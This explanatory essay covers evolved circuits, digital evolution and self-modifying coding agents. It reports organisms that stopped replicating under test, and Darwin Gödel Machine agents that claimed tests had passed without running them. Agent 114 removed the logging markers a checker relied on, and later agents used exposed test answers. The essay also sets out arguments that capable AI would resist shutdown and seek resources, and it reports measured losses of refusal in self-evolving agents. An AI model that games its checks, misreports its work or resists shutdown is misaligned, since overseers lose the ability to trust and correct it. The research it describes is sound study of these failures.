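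During the original run, the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The output should have been a steady 5 volts for the high tone and a steady 0 for the low tone. For a small fraction of the time, however, the high-tone output dropped to 0 when the chip was warm, and the low-tone output jumped to 5 volts when it was cool.

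Temperature shifted the band of frequencies between the two outputs where the circuit's response was uncertain. At 31.2 °C, this band ran from 1.6 to 4.5 kHz. At 43.0 °C its upper edge was above the high test tone, and at 23.5 °C its lower edge was below the low one. Thompson did not find this surprising, because the circuit had no clock and could measure time only by the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

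Even so, the detector's temperature tolerance was narrow by commercial standards. Layzell notes that most integrated circuits work over a range of about 60 °C either side of normal. The cells of Thompson's chip also had a commercial rating, but a manufacturer's rating applies to cells that work as digital logic, so it did not cover the detector, which used them in other ways.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit from the old region lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score straight away, and after 100 more generations, the population had recovered perfect performance. This took about seven hours of testing, compared with two weeks for the original run. When he moved the new population back to the old region, the best circuit again lost some of its score, but another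 member performed perfectly.

The detector performed worse when it was moved elsewhere on the same chip or to a second chip of the same model, but it still worked in both cases.

A whole population may move to new surroundings better than a single circuit, though, because its members are closely related but slightly different, and a difference that is useless in one place may be needed in another. Layzell found a similar effect with a NOT gate that used eight transistors. Unplugging any one of them broke the best circuit, but whichever he removed, at least one of the 50 circuits in the population still scored more than 75% of the maximum. He suggested that a manufacturer might make evolved circuits portable by supplying a population instead of a single design. Each chip would then have to be tested to find the member that suits it, whereas a manufacturer who used one design for every chip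 would have to accept any loss of performance.

Conventional designers avoid this problem by adding parts. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor that typically amplifies current 350 times, though individual specimens range from 200 to 800. An amplifier tailored to one specimen needs only two external resistors but fails with another BC109. Engineers instead use a circuit that works with any specimen above a minimum gain, but it needs about four times as many external components. Evolved circuits may use fewer parts partly because they lack this protection against variation between components.

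### The loss of the XC6200 and the return of open bitstreams

The XC6200 series, which included Thompson's chip, had sold mainly to researchers. *Designing for Xilinx XC6200 FPGAs* (1998) reports that sales were apparently small and that design software therefore developed slowly. Weak sales may help explain why Xilinx dropped the series, but it was hard to replace for experiments in evolution. Later chips had secret formats, and *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes direct changes to their bitstreams as "complicated and error-prone".

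Whitley and colleagues report that later reviews attribute the end of this research less to the chip's withdrawal than to slow testing and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Whitley and colleagues disagree with those reviews and argue that the approach never reached a dead end. Both explanations are probably partly right. Experiments resumed once researchers had an open format again, but the resulting circuits are still small.

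In the meantime, researchers turned to reconfigurable analogue chips and transistor arrays, or built a simpler reconfigurable circuit on top of an ordinary FPGA and evolved that. The second method avoids the secret bitstream, but it works at a more abstract level than changing the configuration directly.

The open format came from Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser, who set out to document the bitstream of the Lattice iCE40 and write free tools for it. They chose this chip because its structure is simple and regular and a cheap development board was available. They first released their work publicly, as Project IceStorm, in March 2015. By late May, free software could turn a circuit description into a working iCE40 bitstream.

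The iCE40 has more complex logic blocks than the XC6216. Each block has 864 configuration bits and eight logic elements, whereas Thompson evolved 18 configuration bits per cell, and each cell had one logic element. To keep the search manageable, Whitley and colleagues used 96 blocks with one active logic element in each, allowed connections only between neighbouring blocks, and let each block take signals from at most two neighbours. They also turned off the feature that lets a signal pass through a block unchanged, which had been important in Thompson's circuit.

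### Four chips of the same model

Before transferring an evolved circuit, Whitley and colleagues measured how much nominally identical chips differ. They built an oscillator by hand, linking all 96 blocks in sequence, and loaded it onto four iCE40 chips. They let each chip warm up in a room at 20 °C.

| Chip (slowest first) | Frequency of the hand-made oscillator, in MHz |
|---|---|
| Chip 4 | 9.37 |
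| Chip 1 | 9.50 |
| Chip 3 | 9.54 |
| Chip 2 | 9.91 |

The fastest chip ran about 6% faster than the slowest. No evolution was involved, so these figures show the ordinary variation that occurs when any unclocked circuit moves between chips.

Whitley and colleagues then loaded the circuit they had evolved to emit pulses at a chosen frequency onto three other chips. On two of them it produced no measurable output. On the third it produced a stronger signal at a different frequency, about 30 kHz, which varied by 5 kHz in either direction.

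Temperature also had a large effect. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts. After the chip cooled, the circuit resumed its usual behaviour. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, no output appeared for several minutes, until the chip approached its normal operating temperature.

In this experiment, the popular claim holds for two of the three chips. But the sample is very small, and the circuit's frequency was unstable even on its own chip. Whitley and colleagues do not report trying to continue the evolution on the silent chips, although continued evolution had restored Thompson's detector in its new region. In *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman describe an older experiment in which Huelsbergen and others evolved an oscillator on an FPGA. They report that its frequency changed only slightly on another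 chip. The evidence does not support a general figure for how well evolved circuits transfer, so anyone who wants to use one on a new chip has to test it there.

Re-evolving the tone detector on an iCE40 in 2022 was harder than evolving the pulse circuit, and the same group also worked on speeding up such experiments. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) report in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* that a run may need 250,000 configurations. They shortened the configuration files by leaving out unnecessary data, such as rows of zeros, since the chip sets its configuration memory to zero before loading. This cut the loading time by up to 79% and would save more than 11 hours in an experiment of that size. Experimenters could use that time to test each candidate under more varied conditions.

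Free software is now available for the rest of the experiment. BitstreamEvolution, an open-source package for the iCE40, can run a search in several ways. Only one measures fitness on the chip, and the developers recommend the others only for checking the software. Whitley's 2024 dissertation at Indiana University, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry*, is on the same subject. Other recent work runs the search in simulation. *Evolution at the edge* (2025), for example, describes how researchers evolved neural networks to control a simulated combustion engine and then ran them on a physical one. Networks evolved this way cannot come to depend on stray signals in the laboratory during the search, but the physical engine may still present conditions that the simulation left out.

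### Liquid crystal and other materials

If selection can use whatever physical properties a chip has, it may also work with materials other than chips. Gordon Pask demonstrated something close to this in 1958, with electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which allowed more growth. Bird and Layzell report that he trained one dish in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, and grew others that responded to magnetism or acidity. They regard Pask's dish as the only device before their radio to have constructed its own sensors.

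Harding and colleagues placed the glass panel of an ordinary liquid crystal display on a 64-contact version of the evolvable motherboard. The genotype specified which external line, if any, each contact connected to, as well as five voltages between −10 and +10 volts. The target was an output below 0.1 volts during a 100 Hz tone and above 0.1 volts during a 5 kHz tone. Each run had 40 candidates and lasted at most 100 generations, each taking about a minute.

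Some runs failed, but one produced a panel that gave the right output most of the time. When Harding and colleagues reloaded the same configuration later, it no longer worked, but two or three more generations of evolution restored the behaviour. They attributed the discrimination to capacitance inside the display. They could not tell whether the instability came from the liquid crystal or another component, and they stressed that they had not yet proved that the crystal was responsible for the result.

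A team led by Wilfried van der Wiel and Hajo Broersma evolved functions in a network of up to 100 gold particles, each 20 nanometres across and acting as a transistor. EEJournal's *Designless brain like chips created through artificial evolution* reports that the scientists do not know exactly how the particles connect. Nobody therefore has a wiring diagram of the network like the one Thompson could draw from his circuit's 1,800 bits.

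## How selection produces instincts that nobody specified

Unlike a tone detector, which has one task, a robot or program that acts on its surroundings has to do many things. Selection jointly shapes what it approaches, what it ignores and when it stops.

### From a score to a tendency

The argument that selection can create unplanned instincts has four steps:

1. Selection responds only to the score that a candidate earns in the test environment.
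2. Any inherited tendency that raises the score tends to spread, whether or not anyone wanted it.
3. A tendency that the tests never exercise cannot change the score, so chance decides whether it spreads.
4. A finished system can therefore have tendencies that its makers neither chose nor observed.

The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, expresses the second and third steps mathematically. As Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out, it does not mention genes or biology, so it applies to programs as well as animals:

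change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z measures how strongly a candidate shows some tendency, w is its number of offspring, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when candidates with more of the tendency leave more offspring. The second term covers changes between parent and offspring, such as mutations.

Suppose that a tenth of a population of robots tends to turn left at obstacles, and that these robots leave an average of 1.2 offspring each while the others leave 1. The covariance between turning left and number of offspring is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the average number of offspring is 1.02. Without mutation, the share of left-turners grows by the first number divided by the second, from 10% to about 11.8% in one generation. If the advantage lasts, the share reaches 90% after about 24 generations, even though nobody specified that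 the robots should turn left.

If a tendency does not affect the score, the covariance averages zero over many generations. In a population of 50, however, it is rarely exactly zero in any single generation, so the tendency may spread because its carriers were lucky or because they also inherited something useful.

### Parasites in Tierra

Selection can produce instincts even without a fitness function. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory the biologist Thomas Ray stocked with a single self-copying program. The program was 80 instructions long, and the memory had room for 60,000. Each copy in turn received a small share of processor time. When the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, starting with those that were old or had made many errors. Occasional random bit flips introduced variation.

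Ray had written the first program to help him debug the simulator, and had given it only the ability to copy itself. It found its own parts by searching for markers, each a pattern of four instructions that had no other function. The pattern 1111 marked its beginning, 1110 its end, and 1100 its copying routine.

A single flipped bit in the third marker turns 1100 into 1110. The program then identifies the start of its copying routine as its own end, measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45. Its offspring have no copying routine and cannot replicate on their own. But Tierra let programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it. When one of these short programs searched for the missing routine, it could find and run a neighbour's.

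The short program was a parasite, and such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, reports that they could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts, because they had only about half as much to copy. Other programs then evolved ways to resist or exploit them:

| Length in instructions | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 80 (Ray's original) | Copied itself |
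| 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Got past that resistance |
| 80, with 19 instructions changed | Captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy itself |
| 61 | Replicated only beside similar programs, which passed control to one another |
| 27 | Sat between two such neighbours and intercepted control |

Ray wrote only the first program in the table. He concluded that the programs had created their own fitness functions, because each program's success came to depend on what its neighbours did. He also quotes a warning that devices of this kind "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", because their criteria might diverge from people's.

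Tierra does not show that ordinary software would evolve like this, because Ray designed its language, which has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses, to survive mutation. A random change to real machine code almost always breaks the program. Even so, Ray chose a simulated computer partly because he feared that evolving programs on a real one might produce viruses that were hard to eradicate.

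### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Most experimenters write a test, and selection can then favour a tendency to behave differently during it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts a case from Charles Ofria's research on self-replicating programs, which could replicate faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study a different benefit, robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication from getting any faster.

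Whenever a mutation occurred, one researcher's system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level at first but then began to climb.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared slow in the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. The rule that deleted fast replicators favoured any mutant with this response, which required no awareness of being tested.

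Ofria then gave the test inputs the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line and, as the population ran, deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

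His second attempt matched the test's inputs to those of normal life, which removed the clue that distinguished the two. It still failed, because a single measurement can miss a tendency that appears only half the time.

The same collection describes an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed which objects were poisonous every generation so that agents could not inherit the answer. Some agents scored highly with neural networks that had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, so an agent could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. They could not detect this instinct to alternate from the scores, but found it by examining the networks. Presenting the objects in random order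 removed the advantage.

### Robots that went dark near food

In Ofria's experiment, the experimenter's rule created the pressure to conceal, but competition between candidates can create it too. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) found this with foraging robots in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*. Discover magazine describes groups of ten robots in an arena with a light-coloured ring for food at one end and a darker ring for poison at the other. The robots were scored on how long they spent near each ring. They could recognise a ring only at close range, but each could emit a blue light that the others' cameras could detect from further away.

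At first the robots flashed at random. Once they began to gather at the food, their lights gave its position away. National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* explains that this was a disadvantage because the ring had room for only eight robots, so they had to push each other aside to feed. By the 50th generation, the robots were much less likely to flash near the food than elsewhere.

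The robots evolved under selection to behave in different ways. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that after around 500 generations, about 60% of the robots never emitted light near food, while about 10% did so most of the time. A third of the robots were strongly attracted to blue light, and another third moved away from it.

Mitri and colleagues explain the variation by a weakening selection pressure. As the lights revealed less, a robot gained less by hiding its own, and mutation kept producing robots that shone. In the Price equation, the covariance between shining and fitness shrank towards zero before the tendency to shine had disappeared. Even someone who knew the scoring rule and the population's history could not have told whether a particular robot would approach a blue light or avoid it.

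The word "deceive" in the magazine headlines is stronger than the evidence requires. A robot that stops emitting light near food withholds information, and it can do that without representing what other robots believe.

Selection can also favour cooperation over concealment. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010), Floreano and Keller review experiments in which robots evolved cooperation and even altruism within a few hundred generations. The review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* attributes such differences to inclusive fitness, which counts the help a robot gives to its relatives as well as its own survival. A robot may sacrifice some of its own chances if the robots it helps share its genotype. Whether selection produces selfish or generous instincts therefore depends on who benefits and how closely they are related.

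### An artificial brain of evolved modules

All these systems were small enough for someone to investigate a surprising result. In 1993 de Garis, an early advocate of evolvable hardware, began a much more ambitious project called CAM-Brain at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. He aimed to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001.

The plan rested on what de Garis called the "complexity independence" of evolutionary algorithms in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996). He argued that it does not matter how complicated a system becomes inside as long as its score keeps rising, so engineers can build things too complex for them to design or understand. He expected this principle to underlie most technologies of the 21st century, but conceded that the method "may not be good science, because its products tend to be black boxes".

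His argument gives no reason, however, to expect good behaviour in situations that the score did not cover.

The neurons existed in a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell updates its state by fixed rules that depend on its neighbours. De Garis had written more than 140,000 of these rules by hand by the end of 1995. Evolution produced the sequence of growth instructions, which made trails of cells extend, turn and branch until they formed the wiring of a neural network.

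To speed up the search, the project commissioned the CAM-Brain Machine, built from Xilinx XC6264 chips, the same family Thompson used. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) give its design figures in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. Each module filled a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 cells. A run with 100 candidates and 600 generations would test 60,000 circuits in about a second, compared with up to 69 minutes on an earlier machine. People would specify what each module should do and how to connect them. The machine's memory would hold about 32,000 modules, with up to 40 million neurons in all.

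The finished brain was to control a life-sized robot kitten called Robokoneko. In *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (Bashor, 1999), de Garis said he would count the project a success if the kitten could amuse an average person for half an hour.

The results fell well short of the plan. When de Garis and colleagues wrote their account in December 1998, the machine and the kitten were both still to come. Their examples of evolved modules were modest. One traced a sine wave, and another output half of a constant input. Genobyte, the Colorado company building the machine, finished it in March 1999. Later that year, a project statement posted on Slashdot, a technology news site, gave the maximum as 75 million neurons in 64,000 modules, which was 7.5% of the original aim. That figure was the machine's capacity, not the size of an evolved brain. De Garis told Bashor that his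 own task for 1999 was to work out architectures starting with a single module.

The plan also called for scoring each module alone, on how well it matched a target, even though in the brain it could receive signals from up to 92 other modules. Every module might pass its own test while the kitten's habits came from combinations of modules that nobody had tested.

### Would such systems protect themselves?

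Some researchers make the stronger claim that sufficiently capable systems will tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, whatever their makers wanted. One argument for this claim is based on the pursuit of goals, and the other on selection.

Steve Omohundro's argument from goals starts with a system that chooses whichever actions it predicts will best achieve its goal. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so a robot able to foresee this has a reason to prevent it. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power and energy, which would help it play more or better games. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly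 counteracted".

Omohundro's argument applies even to a system with no population, ancestors or rivals. He contrasts self-improvement with evolution, which can only put pressure on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. A system that examines and improves itself could look for every weakness it might have, including those no rival has found.

Hendrycks instead argues from selection, using three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. He compares a system that is easy to switch off with one so embedded in a company's daily work that removing it would cause serious disruption. The second is more likely to remain in use and influence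 later designs, even if it has no desire to survive, just as Tierra's parasites exploited their hosts without wanting to.

Selection produces a drive only where there is pressure for it, and many evolved systems never face such pressure. During the evolution of Thompson's tone detector, a computer reset the chip before every test. A circuit could not avoid the reset, and resisting it would not have raised its score, so five thousand generations created no pressure towards self-preservation. In Tierra, by contrast, a program left more copies if it avoided deletion and obtained more processor time, so selection directly favoured staying alive and acquiring resources. The 80-instruction programs that captured their parasites' processor time had quite literally evolved a drive for resources.

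*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* calls these two settings artificial selection, in which a researcher's fitness function sets the goal, and natural selection, in which organisms compete for limited resources without a set target. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on how closely AI development resembles natural selection. He answers the objection by pointing to competition between companies and between armed forces, which may reward whatever works and erode safety measures. For example, a developer whose system follows the rule "never break the law" may lose to one whose system follows only "don't get caught".

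But people still decide which systems to copy, and they can prefer those that are easy to switch off. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent competitive struggles and so stop natural selection. His argument is best read as the claim that if survival in the market depends on being hard to remove, systems with that trait will become more common. Regulators and buyers have some control over whether survival depends on it.

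Omohundro's chess robot would protect itself as a consequence of planning, so the lack of a selection pressure does not answer his argument. This also limits the third step of the argument about instincts. If the tests never involve shutdown, a simple controller's response to it is a matter of chance. But a system that evolved to plan well might work out a response from its goal, including one that no ancestor showed.

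Critics of Omohundro have to challenge his assumptions about goals instead. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that no existing AI technique gives a system goals in the way people have them. It accepts that "goals" is a useful shorthand for designers, but denies that such algorithms could be dangerous in the way he describes. This objection is strong for a program that searches only chess positions, since none of its possible moves affects the power supply, but weaker for the kind of system Omohundro had in mind, which can act on the computer it runs on and predict the results.

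If selection causes self-preservation, we should see it mainly in systems whose behaviour affects whether they stay in use, whereas if goal-seeking causes it, we should see it in any sufficiently capable planner, even one that nobody has ever tried to switch off. Coding agents that game their tests do not show which explanation is right, because both selection for a high score and deliberate pursuit of one could produce that behaviour.

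## Programs that rewrite their own code

Programs could rewrite parts of themselves long before language models existed. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO could alter and test its own problem-solving rules. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and removed unproductive rules. Many current systems replace the user with a benchmark, a set of tasks that a computer can score, so they can run for days without anyone judging individual changes.

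A program that rewrites its own code is usually a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it. This code gives the model instructions, runs commands for it and controls the order of work. Ren and colleagues call this code the scaffold, and note that changes to it are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

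*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known example of a program that rewrites its own code. The program's name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The 2025 program tests its changes instead of proving that they are beneficial.

They started with a single agent, written in Python around the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, which could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Each cycle then went as follows:

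1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of working agents. An agent's chance rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent's logs from the benchmark go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code. The altered copy is the child.
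4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents face a longer test.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent could change its tools, instructions and way of working, but not the language model, the benchmark, how the archive was maintained, the rule for choosing parents or the procedure that turned logs into proposals.

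These changes are much larger than the bit flips in a circuit's genotype, and the language model bases each one on some evidence. In one early change, an agent replaced its whole-file overwrite command with one that swaps a given passage for another and reports an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. Many later improvements built on that version. Other agents began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to pick the best.

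A run produced only 80 new designs in about two weeks. Thompson tested up to 250,000 designs for his tone detector in about the same time.

### What the rewriting achieved

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent must make a described change to an existing Python project, often across several files, while Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

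The score rose more steeply on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided selection, from 14.0% to 38.0%. Some of that gain was therefore specific to those tasks or due to luck, which is expected when a search keeps whatever scores well on a small sample.

Two comparison runs show where the gains came from. In one, the original agent made every edit, so no improvement in programming skill fed back into later edits. Its scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other run had no archive and always edited the latest version that still worked, so one poor change made every later improvement harder. The archive mattered because progress was uneven, and the best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents.

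The changes also helped outside the original run. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark it had never attempted during the run. These results are good evidence that the rewriting made the agent better at programming in general, although both benchmarks measure only programming.

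### An agent that changed its own evidence

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe a different run, meant to address a fault in the language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result as plain text without running the command. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed, though it had never run them.

To detect this, the experimenters had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If these markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent earned up to one point for avoiding such imitations. It could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model, but only if it had avoided imitations. Its final score was the average over three tasks, so a perfect score was 2.0.

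The run lasted 150 cycles. Agent 96 scored 1.67, equivalent to two perfect tasks and one half-perfect one. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported result when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check that relied on them no longer worked.

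The edit recorded the same tool calls in a different format, and a comment in the code read "Use structured format instead of text markers". Someone who didn't know how the scoring worked could easily have taken it for harmless tidying. The result didn't require any intention to cheat, because the system would have rewarded the same edit whatever the reason for it.

The experimenters had also hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. Gaming was less frequent than when the functions were visible, but it still occurred.

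Thompson's tone detector could not have raised its score in this way, because the equipment that scored it was outside the cells that evolution could change. Layzell's accidental radios exploited a weakness in their fitness function, but they could not alter the frequency meter. Its readings therefore meant the same thing throughout, and an oscilloscope could show what the meter had not measured.

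Agent 114 could not alter its scoring function either, but that function read a log that the agent's own code wrote. An edit could therefore raise the score by stopping the false reports or by changing the record of them. When a program can edit the evidence about its behaviour, a higher score no longer shows whether the behaviour or only the record has changed.

The problem can also grow over time. Agent 114's children would inherit its logging code, and the rule for choosing parents favours high scores. Selection would then tend to favour agents whose faults no longer appear in the record over those whose faults are still logged accurately. Moving the logging code outside the code that agents can edit would prevent this particular failure.

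But even a test that agents cannot edit may become unreliable when the language model improves. Roesner and Kohno (2026) report in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that agents could access the answers in the test set-ups of the Darwin Gödel Machine and one of its successors. A newer model found and used them. The older models in the original experiments may never have done so, which would explain why the flaw went unnoticed.

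### Which parts became changeable

Later systems have changed almost every part of the original cycle by letting the program edit more of itself or by giving it a better fixed procedure.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) changed the choice of parent in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They had found that a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants, while a mediocre one may start a productive line. Their system therefore judges an agent by its whole family:

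estimated potential = tests passed by the agent and its descendants / tests taken by the agent and its descendants

Suppose that agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 4 of 10 each, while agent B passes 5 of 10 and its two children pass 7 of 10 each. The older rule ranks A higher because its own score is higher. The new rule counts the children's results too, so it ranks B higher, with 19/30 (63%) against 14/30 (47%) for A.

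Wang and colleagues compared these estimates with how well each agent's descendants eventually performed. The correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the rules of two earlier systems. Their best agent solved 56.7% of 60 tasks selected from SWE-bench, and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%. The new rule was fixed, like the old one, so the agents could edit no more of the system than before. The weak correlations for the older rules mean that a self-modifying program's current performance is poor evidence of what its later versions will be able to do.

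In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let programs edit the procedure that proposes changes to their code. Each program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The language model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parent programs remained fixed.

This let the system improve at tasks other than programming. Its median score over five runs at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 0.71. The first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so these figures exaggerate the gain. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for the task scored 0.59, and the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

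A transfer test gives clearer evidence that the programs had become better at improving programs. The researchers had agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics produce graders for mathematical proofs. Over 50 cycles, the score rose by 0.63 when they carried over both the task agent and the meta agent, by 0.62 with only the meta agent, and by 0.10 with only the task agent. It did not rise when they carried over neither.

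The meta agents had written code to track their performance and to keep notes between cycles. In one note, they recorded that the latest version accepted 94% of papers and attributed this to an earlier change that had overcorrected. Such notes may help an engineer follow what happened, but the program writes them and can also rewrite the code that produces them.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) went further in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* by letting the evaluators evolve too. An evaluator is an agent, such as a code reviewer, that grades other agents' work. The system freezes each evaluator for a period and compares it with challengers at the end. A challenger replaces it only if it does better on a fixed set of examples that people or objective tests have already labelled. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they are not comparable with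 the new ones.

The fixed examples limit how much worse an evaluator can become. If Q is an evaluator's true score on them, and every estimate of Q is accurate to within η, then

Q(new evaluator) ≥ Q(old evaluator) − 2η

With estimates accurate to 3 percentage points, a replacement could therefore be at most 6 points worse than the version it replaced. This limit applies only to what the fixed examples measure, and evolved reviewers of research papers turned out to be too lenient towards papers written by AI. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by adding to the pool papers that a previous reviewer had accepted, and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. People had to notice this bias in the evaluator, just as experimenters had to notice faults in their fitness functions.

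The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence used for each edit but keeps the evaluation the same. Earlier systems typically showed the editing agent one failed attempt at one task. This system also lets the agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the archive. If an agent fails two tasks in the same way, the cause is more likely to be a general weakness than a peculiarity of one task.

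| System | What the program can rewrite | What people changed or kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, instructions and way of working | Fixed model, proposal procedure, choice of parents and tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same | New rule for choosing parents, fixed during a run |
| Hyperagents | Also the procedure that proposes changes | Fixed model, choice of parents and tests |
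| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Also the evaluators | Fixed scoring system and labelled examples |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its tools, instructions and way of working | New kinds of evidence for each edit |

Scores have risen a great deal since 2025, but much of the rise comes from better language models. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a small open model solved 68.3% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks before any self-modification, well above the 50% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached at the end of its run. Self-modification raised this to 78.3%, and the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to about 93%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects figures from systems that used different models and sometimes different tasks, so their final scores cannot be ranked against each other.

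On DeepSWE, a newer programming benchmark, the Red Queen system's agent solved 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search, using GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort. Under the same conditions, a system with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%, and the model without an evolved scaffold solved 68.8%. At high effort, the model solved 83.0% without an evolved scaffold and the evolved agent solved 85.7%, so the gain shrank from about 13 points to less than 3.

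### Measured losses of safety

Benchmarks like these reward an agent for completing tasks and rarely, if ever, give it a reason to refuse one. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) therefore measured separately how an agent's safety changes as it modifies its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow. Some of their results appear below with those of later work.

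| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past programming strategies | Requests for harmful code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow for programming tasks | Requests for harmful code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Weights, through self-training | Refusal rate | 96–99% | About 70–75% |
| Weights of an agent that operates a computer | Risky tasks completed unsafely | 39.5% | 55.3% |

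The first two rows come from Shao and colleagues. The third comes from *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), which found the same pattern in three model families and with two self-training methods. Most of the loss occurred within the first 200 of 500 training steps. The last row comes from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), a review that found reports of declining safety for every kind of self-modification it examined.

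The loss of safety in these agents was unintended. The workflow in the second row had evolved to produce three answers and choose the best, which is a sensible way to write programs. But the selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer, and when the request was for malicious software, that answer was often the most harmful.

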